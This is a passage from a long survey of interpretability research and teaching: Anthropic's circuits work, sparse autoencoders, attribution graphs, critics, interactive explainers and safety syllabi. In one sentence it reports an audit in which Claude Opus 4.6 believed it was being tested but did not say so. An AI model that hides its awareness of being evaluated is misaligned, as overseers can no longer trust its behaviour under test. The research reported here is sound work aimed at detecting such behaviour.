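In July 2025, Olah returned to the paper in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. In 2021, the group could not extract features from superposition, so it described heads through the eigenvalues of matrices. By 2025, sparse autoencoders had made it possible to talk about features directly. Olah used three related features for any property X that a model can detect. X means the property is present at the current token, prev(X) means it was present at the previous token, and say(X) makes the model produce an output with that property.

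| Part of a head | Description in 2021 | Description in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OV circuit of a copying head | Mostly positive eigenvalues from embedding to logits | Turns X into say(X) |
| OV circuit of a previous-token head | Moves information one token forward | Turns X into prev(X) |
| QK circuit of an induction head | Mostly positive eigenvalues in the product with the previous-token head | A query with X looks for a key with prev(X) |
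| OV circuit of an induction head | Mostly positive eigenvalues from embedding to logits | Turns X into say(X) |

A student can follow the Dursley example without knowing what an eigenvalue is. The query at the last "urs" matches the key prev(urs) at "ley", which marks that the token before "ley" was "urs". The head then writes say(ley), which makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

The new description also explains why the old measure worked. In a small model, token embeddings are roughly the simplest features X, and the rows of W_U, which produce the logits, are roughly the features say(X). If a head turns each X into its own say(X), the table relating the X features to the say(X) features has large positive numbers on its diagonal and little elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are positive.

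Olah extended the same scheme to longer matches by adding a second rule to the induction head's QK circuit. If the token before the query is Y, the head attends more to a key with Y two tokens before it. At the last "urs", Y is "D", which is also two tokens before "ley", so "ley" satisfies both rules. In 2021 this required another term in the six-dimensional tensor.

Features also make copying easier to define. Elhage and colleagues had noticed heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. The 2021 definition fitted these heads badly because they do not copy tokens. Described with features, one of them might turn "plural" into say(plural), just as another head turns "ley" into say(ley).

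The simpler account depends on having good features, which sparse autoencoders recover only approximately. Olah presented it as a conceptual sketch with no new experiments, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Later the same month, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a method that explains a head's attention weights by the pairs of features that produce them.

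## The Transformer Circuits thread, 2022 to 2026

In the 2021 framework, Anthropic's researchers had found induction heads only in toy models and could not interpret most MLP neurons. The thread's later articles took up both problems, and most of the main ones each teach one new idea.

### Induction heads in large models

In March 2022, the group argued that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. They measured this ability by comparing a model's error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. If the error is 2.8 at the 50th token and 2.4 at the 500th, the model has gained 0.4 from the extra context.

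Early in training, models with two or more layers go through a short period in which in-context learning improves abruptly and induction heads form. To test whether the two are connected, the researchers changed the architecture to let each key include information about the previous token, which makes induction heads easier to build. The heads and the improvement then both came earlier. In small models, removing the heads also removed much of the in-context learning. The evidence for large models with MLP layers is mostly correlational.

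In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained small transformers on artificial data and held chosen activations fixed throughout training, as if one part of the mechanism already worked. They found three subcircuits that have to develop together. The effect is similar to multiplying three numbers. If each part works 10% as well as it should, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, while at 90% it is 0.73.

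### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the explanation for polysemantic neurons that *Zoom In* had proposed two years earlier. They trained a tiny network to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x gives the strength of each feature, W compresses the list, Wᵀ expands it again, and b shifts each result. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

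L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and two dimensions, W assigns each feature an arrow on a plane. When all the features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones arrows at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it keeps all five, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

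The pentagon works because a negative b and the ReLU remove small overlaps. In this example, every arrow has length 1.2 and b is −0.445 for every feature. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds 1.2 × 1.2 × cos 72° = 0.445 to each neighbour's total, which b cancels.

| Features present | Totals for features 1 to 5, before adding b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44, 0.45, −1.16, −1.16, 0.45 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
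| 1 and 2 | 1.89, 1.89, −0.72, −2.33, −0.72 | 1.44, 1.44, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.28, 0.89, 0.28, −0.72, −0.72 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone, and exaggerates two neighbouring features when they appear together. When features 1 and 3 appear together, it loses both and outputs feature 2, which was absent. Such mistakes add little to the average error if each feature is absent 90% of the time, because two or more then appear together in only 8% of cases. That rises to 81% if each is absent half the time.

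### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features this way, researchers need a method for separating them again. Anthropic's October 2023 article *Towards Monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of features f and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

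The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features, with λ setting the balance. For example, take x = (3, 4), λ = 0.1, no shifts, and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two at strengths 3 and 4 reconstructs x exactly, with a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Using only the third at strength 5 also reconstructs x exactly, with a loss of 0.5, so training favors the single feature. Lowering its strength to 4.95 reduces the loss slightly further (0.0025 + 0.495 = 0.4975), which is why these autoencoders tend to underestimate how active a feature is.

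The autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving each fᵢ and doubling the length of its direction. The 2023 version prevented this by keeping all directions at length 1. The version Anthropic used in 2024 instead multiplies each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its direction.

The 2023 experiment split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. A person then scored, out of 14, how well a label explained each neuron or feature. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. In May 2024 the group extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. When the researchers fixed that feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

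Such experiments confirm that a feature affects the output, but not that the autoencoder has found the model's own units. This is because the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately from few features, and a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several.

### From Dallas to Austin

A sparse autoencoder finds active features but does not show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, which show these steps. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the MLP layers do. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to interpret.

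For one prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights from the original model and add a correction wherever the replacement model's results differ from the original's. With these held fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a single number. In the graph, features are points and these effects are lines, and a program removes the weak ones. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which represent computation the method could not explain.

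A companion article applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its completion of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that make the model output "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both a two-step route and a shortcut.

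To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople", though places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention. This is much better evidence than an attention diagram, because a wrong account of the middle step would probably not predict the new answers.

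The group reported that graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Each graph also explains only one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explained in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this was deliberate, because superposition creates weights between unrelated features and a graph for one prompt avoids most of them. The first graphs also did not explain why attention heads attend where they do, which Kamath and colleagues began to address four months later.

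### Feature displays that misled readers

Readers of an attribution graph can open each feature and see the texts that activate it most. In April 2025, Anthropic warned that some of these displays had been misleading. The published displays used an open dataset with too little variety, which made some features seem to be specifically about making bombs. The researchers had better evidence than their readers because they had labelled those features using internal displays built from other data.

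For one feature they wrote more varied prompts and compared the activations with the strongest example in the public display.

| Text | Activation, relative to the public display's maximum |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| A question about "bomb" as slang | 113.5% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The feature responds to the word in many contexts. *Feature Visualization* had warned in 2017 that dataset examples can hide what a neuron responds to. The researchers now advised readers to consider which prompts might be missing and to try new ones.

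In May 2026, Anthropic described a related problem that more varied data would not solve. When a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass, two features active on "green" had nearly identical displays. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature mattered for colour codes in computer programs, where suppressing it changed the model's code for green to the code for blue.

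The researchers also looked at which later features each feature connects to. They asked Opus 4.7 to rank look-alike features by how likely each was to change an answer, and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Across ten groups of features, Opus scored 0.457 from the activating texts alone and 0.381 with the connections added, a modest gain.

### Attention heads with several jobs

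*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring attention heads across a large body of text instead of one sentence. Its first example is a poetry head that works like an induction head but matches sounds instead of words. At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", which has the same "ee" sound, and predicts another line break.

Another head, in an early layer, does three unrelated things. It connects "776" to "1" in the year 1776, connects "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and helps measure how long a line of text is. The researchers discovered only by testing every year individually that it attends strongly from 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, and they could not explain why.

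A third head detects the item that does not belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head was much harder to interpret in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A diagram of words and lines could not have explained this, because the information was at a word that has nothing to do with Zambia.

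Luger and colleagues still have no attention-layer equivalent of the transcoder. They want to split attention heads that do several jobs into separate units, but some of those jobs may be too complicated to describe briefly.

### Reading what a model has not written

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in ordinary language and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

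Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a simpler calculation. They estimated how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

The "Jacobian lens" then converts an intermediate vector into a ranking of words:

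lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The top words are the ones the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these words to the global workspace, from the neuroscience theory that people are aware of information the brain makes available to many processes at once. When they suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations,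 calculates a separate J for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

### Outside checks and criticism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is an outside test of attribution graphs on a known mechanism. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had identified neurons in GPT-2 that make years before the starting year less likely and later years more likely.

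Goodfire found features that favoured large numbers, as expected, and unexpected ones that distinguished odd from even. But the most influential feature favoured years above about 12 whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature worked only for starting years from 6 to 14. The transcoder found relevant features but seemed to split one general rule into many narrow ones. An attribution graph may therefore describe the rule behind an answer poorly even when it explains that single answer well.

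Others question whether sparse autoencoders are worth the effort. Neel Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, spent most of 2024 working on them with a team there. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said of that work, "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024". Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress directly.

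Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now disputes the thread's starting point. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In the famous circuit that seemed to store a car in dog detectors, no later neuron reads the combination. It attributes most of the confusing neurons to flaws in the network's design. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

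Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a recent language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse and predictable enough to study directly. As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% estimate depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. Earlier studies found the most confusion among weak activations. The mathematics of the pentagon still holds for the toy network, but Cammarata's results cast doubt on how much of it applies to real networks.

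Researchers at Anthropic have partly agreed with these critics. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. The neurons they chose detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved away from decomposing models completely and towards work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and that there is a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour.

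### The thread and Distill as places to learn

Distill's founders, Olah and Carter, both co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, and the thread still uses interactive figures like Distill's. Some are versions of the researchers' own tools, such as the Jacobian lens viewer. *HeadVis* has readers guess where a poem's tokens will attend, then hover over them to check. Making this kind of prediction improved recall in experiments on charts.

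The thread also has a salaried staff, which Distill lacked. Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members in 2024, according to a monthly update in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Distill's volunteers struggled to edit other people's articles. Anthropic's team mainly publishes its own work, and outsiders cannot simply submit articles to the thread.

One company therefore decides what the thread publishes, and no journal reviews it. Invited comments partly replace that review. Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes contributions from several outside experts on the workspace paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report several rounds of exchange with Lindsey, during which the paper changed partly in response to their questions. They marked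 the passages in their comment that discuss later findings, so readers can follow some of the process. However, Anthropic chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the paper.

Much of the research is on Claude models whose weights are private, so students cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on the model in the article. They can run similar experiments on open models. Anthropic has released a library for making attribution graphs, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Anthropic does not maintain its *headvis* code, which also does not let users enter new sentences, as the researchers did to test their guess about the head that looks for the odd one out.

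The monthly notes, which began in May 2023, have no counterpart in Distill. They let students see half-finished work and failed explanations, which polished articles usually leave out. But they also contain corrections, including the April 2025 warning about bomb features. A student who reads only the March 2025 articles could miss the warning and still think a feature for the word "bomb" is about making bombs.

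## Interactive explainers and self-published articles outside Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic could pay a team to make interactive articles, but most other authors could not. In July 2021, Distill's editors advised authors to publish on their own websites or submit to VISxAI, a yearly workshop on explaining AI with visualizations. Since then, a large conference has opened a track for blog posts, small teams have built tools that teach how language models work, and AI models have begun to write interactive figures.

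### A workshop and a conference track

VISxAI is part of IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualization. VISxAI (2024) called for "explainables", visual articles that explain how AI techniques work. VISxAI (2023) suggested submitting a "Distill-style" blog post, a notebook that combines code, text and pictures, or an article in Idyll, a language for writing interactive articles. By 2025, VISxAI accepted any format but required the narrative to be visual and interactive. Of the remaining venues, it asks for the work closest to Distill's, but it is small, and IEEE VIS gave its ninth edition, in 2026, a single afternoon.

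The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, started its blog post track in 2022. ICLR justifies the track much as Distill's founders justified their journal, arguing that blog posts earn little recognition, so mostly established researchers and companies with their own designers write them regularly. The track accepts posts that review earlier work, reinterpret a method or describe an idea that failed, and authors can present accepted posts at the main poster session.

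ICLR's *A more open process* explains that authors send an anonymous version of their post to a public code repository, and a program turns it into a working web page. Reviewers read that page and publish their reviews on OpenReview, which also handles ICLR's papers. ICLR asks reviewers not to search the repository for the authors' names. In 2022, many submissions needed reworking once they were online, and the new procedure exposes such faults before review.

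Authors must also declare any conflict of interest with the papers they discuss, and may not use a post to advertise their own or their laboratory's past publications. Distill had no such rule. Much of its Circuits thread built on its contributors' earlier articles and would probably have been hard to publish under this one.

ICLR (2025) counted 49 posters from the track, and ICLR (2026) counted 58. Each count exceeds the 43 entries Distill published in total, but the track's organizers deliberately ask for less work than Distill did. They cite Distill's advice that an article may take more than 100 hours as a standard to avoid, and they want clear writing rather than "dynamic visualizations", though authors may still include interactive figures. The track therefore gives academic credit for explanations, as Distill hoped to do, but mostly for text.

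### Explainers built as tools

Several of the best-known explainers since 2021 are self-published. Brendan Bycroft, a software engineer from New Zealand, made LLM Visualization, a walk through a language model "down to every add & multiply". Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes its example, a model with about 85,000 parameters that sorts six letters alphabetically. Given C, A, B, B, C, A, it should produce A, A, B, B, C, C, one letter at a time. The model is small enough for Bycroft to draw all of it as a three-dimensional structure that readers can move around. However, readers cannot give it their own text. Cho and colleagues, who built the rival Transformer Explainer, also think so much arithmetic at once may overwhelm beginners.

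Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) publishes the AI Explorables, the short articles that showed no significant advantage over static copies in the trial with 605 people. One of them, Adam Pearce's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, is among the examples VISxAI shows prospective authors. The Explorables are closer to Distill's articles than the other explainers, because each presents its author's argument and supports it with figures.

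Neuronpedia is a website where researchers and learners can look up the features and attention heads of language models. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia released its code and four terabytes of data in March 2025. It added Anthropic's attribution graphs in June 2025 and has since worked with Google DeepMind and the MIT Media Lab. A student who has read about the Dallas experiment can make a similar graph on the site for an open model. The site gives little guidance on what to look for, so it works best alongside an article.

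### What a learner does in Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence and a picture of GPT-2 as coloured bands running from left to right. The learner can type a different sentence, such as "Data visualization empowers". The program splits it into tokens, with "empowers" becoming "em" and "powers", and draws a band for each token through the model to a list of possible next words. The band's width shows how many numbers represent the token at that point.

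Clicking on "Embedding" shows the token and position vectors that the model adds together before the first layer. Clicking on "Attention" starts an animation in which blue queries and red keys combine into a purple grid of scores. The model then scales the grid, hides later tokens and applies softmax. These steps match the worked example for "The cat sat" but use real numbers from GPT-2, which learners can see by hovering over a cell. The tool shows one head in one layer at a time, with buttons for switching to the others.

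The last part shows how the model chooses a word. The model divides each logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. If two words have logits of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4 and 2, which gives 88% and 12%. A temperature of 2 halves them, which gives 62% and 38%. In an example from Cho and colleagues, "visualize" has a probability of 73% at a low temperature. At a high temperature it has 22%, and the other four candidates have almost as much.

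A second control, top-p, keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.4, only "visualize" stays at the low temperature. At the high temperature, "visualize" (22.3%) and "create" (20.6%) both stay, and rescaling raises their probabilities to 52% and 48%. A learner who moves the slider can see that temperature, often described as a "creativity" setting, only makes the probabilities more or less equal. Clicking "Generate" adds the chosen word to the sentence, and the model starts again.

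A 20-page guide for beginners highlights the part of the picture that each page explains. On the advice of machine learning instructors, the designers treated residual connections as secondary and drew them as thin lines. The residual stream is central to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, so students who go on to interpretability research will have to revise their understanding of the model.

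The tool took more than a year to design, with three rounds of feedback. It has reached over 490,000 users in more than 200 countries, which suggests large demand. But the long design process fits the editors' view that effort is the main obstacle.

### Articles in Distill's layout

Distill's template remained in use after the journal stopped publishing. One of the self-published articles that use it is *World Models* (2018), which Ha and Schmidhuber published from an account that didn't show their names. ICLR's organizers recommend the article to authors as an example of how to keep a web page anonymous during review. ICLR's blog post track is now one of the largest users of Distill's design. Its sample post uses a layout named "distill", from a free website template called al-folio.

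Many researchers also make a simpler page for each paper, with a summary, pictures and sometimes a demonstration. *Paper2Web* (2025) collected 10,700 papers with such homepages to study what makes them effective. Self-publication is common, as Distill's editors had predicted, but a homepage that advertises a paper usually takes much less work than an article that teaches its contents.

### Can AI models write the figures?

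AI models have greatly reduced the effort an interactive article takes, the first of the two obstacles that Distill's editors named. For *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026), Wang, Wang and Wen of NYU Shanghai had six models write 2,497 explorable explanations of 127 computing concepts. By comparison, Distill published 28 stand-alone articles in about five years.

Many AI-written figures look finished but do not work. In *InteractScience*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 30 models detailed plans for 150 scientific demonstrations, including the controls each page needed and what they should do. Simulated users then tried the controls. GPT-5, the best model by this measure, passed every test on only 16% of the demonstrations.

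A person trying the pages might not notice the faults. With most models, including GPT-5, more than 85% of simulated sequences of clicks and slider movements ran without trouble. But when the researchers inspected 90 pages from three models, they found scientific or logical errors in 53% and wrong numbers or parameters in 48%. One page about a weight on a spring closely resembled the original but drew the spring incorrectly. Chen and colleagues warn teachers not to give such pages to learners until an expert has checked them.

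*I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap. It contains specifications for 201 interactive pages based on research papers, and measures how often a page starts and how often a simulated action changes something on it. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Pages that start, by field | Actions that change the page, by field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98–100% | 48–66% |
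| Gemini 3.1 | 78–97% | 28–48% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 93–100% | 12–19% |

In one case, the model Kimi K2.5 produced a polished page with a slider, a scatter plot and a switch, none of which did anything. The page GPT-5.4 produced for comparison was plainer, but its controls worked.

The measure is rough. It checks for changes in the page's elements, so it can miss a figure that redraws itself as pixels, and it counts a change as a success even if the new picture is wrong. The models also had to write each page in one attempt, without testing it, and the study did not include Claude. Developers have since released stronger models, and a system that runs its own page and clicks the buttons would probably find most of the controls that do nothing, but not necessarily a spring that moves incorrectly.

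Wang and colleagues tried to measure something closer to teaching value. They describe each page as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A page about a sorting algorithm might have the states "ready", "running", "paused" and "finished". They compare these states and actions with an ideal set for the same concept. If the ideal has five states and the page has three, one part of the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

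On a sample of ordinary pages, the combined score correlated with people's ratings of interactivity at 0.73, compared with 0.53 for an AI model that judged screenshots. Automatically written software tests correlated negatively with the ratings, at −0.60, perhaps because complicated pages break simple tests. On a second sample, which the researchers chose to include attractive pages with weak interaction, the combined score's correlation fell to 0.21. The method also does not check whether the content is correct, and most of the models were old or small.

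The second obstacle, the rare mix of skills, has proved harder to remove. The models in *InteractScience* did not have to decide what a figure should show, because the plan specified it. For *PaperVoyager*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built reference pages for 19 scientific topics. Experts with doctoral training chose which mechanisms readers should explore, AI models drafted the code, and the experts corrected its logic until it matched the source. This is probably a good division of labour for an author today. It saves much of the programming but still leaves the author to do the part of the work that exposed gaps in Goh's understanding of momentum.

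*PaperVoyager* also describes an agent that does the whole job alone, and reports that the agent beats ordinary models. Those scores deserve little weight. The agent scores 84.4 and the model Qwen-Max 39.2 in the paper's table, but 80.7 and 80.2 in its text. Most of the score also depends on comments in which the model describes the purpose of its own code.

### What still runs

An interactive figure can stop working even if nobody changes it. The original Lucid notebooks no longer run as written in Colab, Google's notebook service, because the *Lucid* instructions tell users to switch to version 1 of TensorFlow, which Colab has since dropped. Guillaume_M, a user of a course forum, found that Colab had dropped it when an unrelated notebook stopped working. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the last change to Lucid was in February 2023, and its owners have archived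 the code.

Volunteers have kept the method usable. One has adapted a copy of Lucid to TensorFlow 2, and others wrote *Lucent*, a version for PyTorch, which most researchers now use. Lucent's developers, who have no connection with Lucid's, still call it "pre-alpha". Teachers should run every exercise before they assign it.

OpenAI's Microscope, launched in 2020, gave every neuron in several vision models its own link, so that readers could check claims about specific neurons, such as the car detector in *Zoom In*, an example OpenAI used at launch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* quotes the company's hope that the site would provide "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term study. Because the images are already generated, displaying them does not require a working copy of Lucid. But the links work only as long as OpenAI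 hosts the site, and anyone who wanted to add a new model in the same way would need the archived code.

Figures that run entirely in the reader's browser are more likely to keep working. Goh's momentum sliders and Transformer Explainer need only someone to host their files, and the code for both is public. Transformer Explainer downloads GPT-2 to the reader's computer, so its makers do not have to pay for a server to run the model.

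### Who does the editors' work

Distill edited articles, mentored authors, gave collaborators a neutral place to publish and kept an archive. Its successors have divided up this work unevenly.

| Successor | Editing | Mentoring | Neutral venue | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISxAI | Selects submissions | No | Yes | Shows selected past articles |
| ICLR blog track | Reviewers' comments | No | Yes | All years on one site |
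| Neuronpedia | No | No | Yes, for tools and data | Features and heads, not articles |
| Self-published page | Colleagues, if asked | Colleagues, if asked | Only on a separate site | While the authors maintain it |
| AI models | Draft and revise code | Comments on request | No | No |

Nobody offers first-time authors anything like the 50 hours of help that Distill's editors gave some early articles. Machine learning instructors advised Cho and colleagues, but a student working alone has no such help. Automatic feedback may fill part of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest returning their scores to the model that wrote a page so that it can improve the interaction. Such feedback could reveal that readers can't pause an animation, but someone who understands both the subject and the reader still has to decide whether the animation is the right way to explain the idea.

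## What fellowships and universities assign, 2020 to 2026

*Zoom In* has stayed on reading lists longer than any other Distill article. Safety courses required it from early 2022 until at least 2024, and a Berkeley reading group still assigned it in 2026. *Feature Visualization* was assigned for a much shorter time. Short introductions, critical essays and texts on transformers have largely replaced the older articles.

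### One safety course and its descendants

The longest record comes from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). EA Cambridge ran the course, and Richard Ngo designed the curriculum. According to Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), the latest round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Facilitators in the next round would receive $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks.

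For that round, from January to March 2022, Ngo made *Zoom In* a core reading in week 6 and estimated it would take 35 minutes. An undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List* adapted from the course makes it optional. This list is probably based on an older version of the course, because it still requires an essay that Ngo had made optional by late 2021.

By late 2022, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* had a week on interpretability. The required readings were *Feature Visualization* (20 minutes), *Zoom In* (35), a short essay by Olah on reverse engineering (10) and two pieces by other researchers (30 together), for a total of 95 minutes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* was further reading. Ngo estimated 90 minutes for that paper alone, which may be why it never became compulsory.

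BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, later took over the programme. In 2023, its *Unit 6* kept *Zoom In*, made *Feature Visualization* optional and required *Toy Models of Superposition*. A later version of the unit, on mechanistic interpretability, dates from May 2024 or after. It kept *Zoom In* and dropped *Feature Visualization* and the *Mathematical Framework* entirely. Its other required readings were an introduction to the field, an explanation of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, and two essays on whether interpretability makes AI safer, one of them called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

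By July 2026, *Unit 4* of BlueDot Impact's newer course on technical AI safety required nothing from Distill. The first part had four items, including an interview with Neel Nanda and an essay called *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. BlueDot allowed 35 minutes for all four, the same time Ngo had allowed for *Zoom In* alone. The second part, on interpretability in practice, took an hour and covered probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

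| Course | *Zoom In* | *Feature Visualization* | *Mathematical Framework* | *Toy Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, about 2021 | Optional | Not listed | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| Ngo, early 2022 | Required | Not required | Not required | Not yet published |
| Ngo, late 2022 | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |
| BlueDot Impact, 2023 | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
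| BlueDot Impact, 2024 or later | Required | Not listed | Not listed | Optional |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The table shows that courses came to spend less time on how researchers study image networks and more on whether the research is worth doing. Ngo raised that question in a 2022 discussion prompt, asking participants whether they believed the claims in *Zoom In* and how those claims might be false. From 2024, participants had to read critics who argued at length against the research.

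Among BlueDot Impact's other courses, a short one required *Zoom In* in Unit 4, on how AI systems "think", while Unit 4 of the advanced course opened with *Toy Models of Superposition*.

Other groups copy these lists. TAISI, which ran an AI safety fellowship in Toronto in autumn 2025, states that its curriculum is almost a copy of BlueDot's. An article may therefore appear on five syllabuses because one person chose it. That choice also depends on the article's length, its reputation and whether it is free to read. None of these syllabuses includes test results on what participants learned from a particular article. *Zoom In*'s long run shows that course designers found it useful, but not that readers understood it better than they would have understood another text.

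### What university courses kept

University reading lists are longer and less uniform than fellowship lists. Ganguli's list for Stanford's *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI* has well over 100 items, none marked as required, and the newest is from September 2025. Its section on finding circuits begins with Distill's Circuits thread, but the list does not include *Feature Visualization*. The first items on transformers include Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer*, along with *Attention Is All You Need* and videos from 3Blue1Brown.

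In *AI Interpretability*, Fithian (2026) sets out a graduate reading group at Berkeley. *Zoom In* is the only text for week 3, and Fithian calls it the "canonical introduction" to mechanistic interpretability. The group reads two sceptical essays by Nanda in week 4, and Anthropic's articles on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs in weeks 12 and 13.

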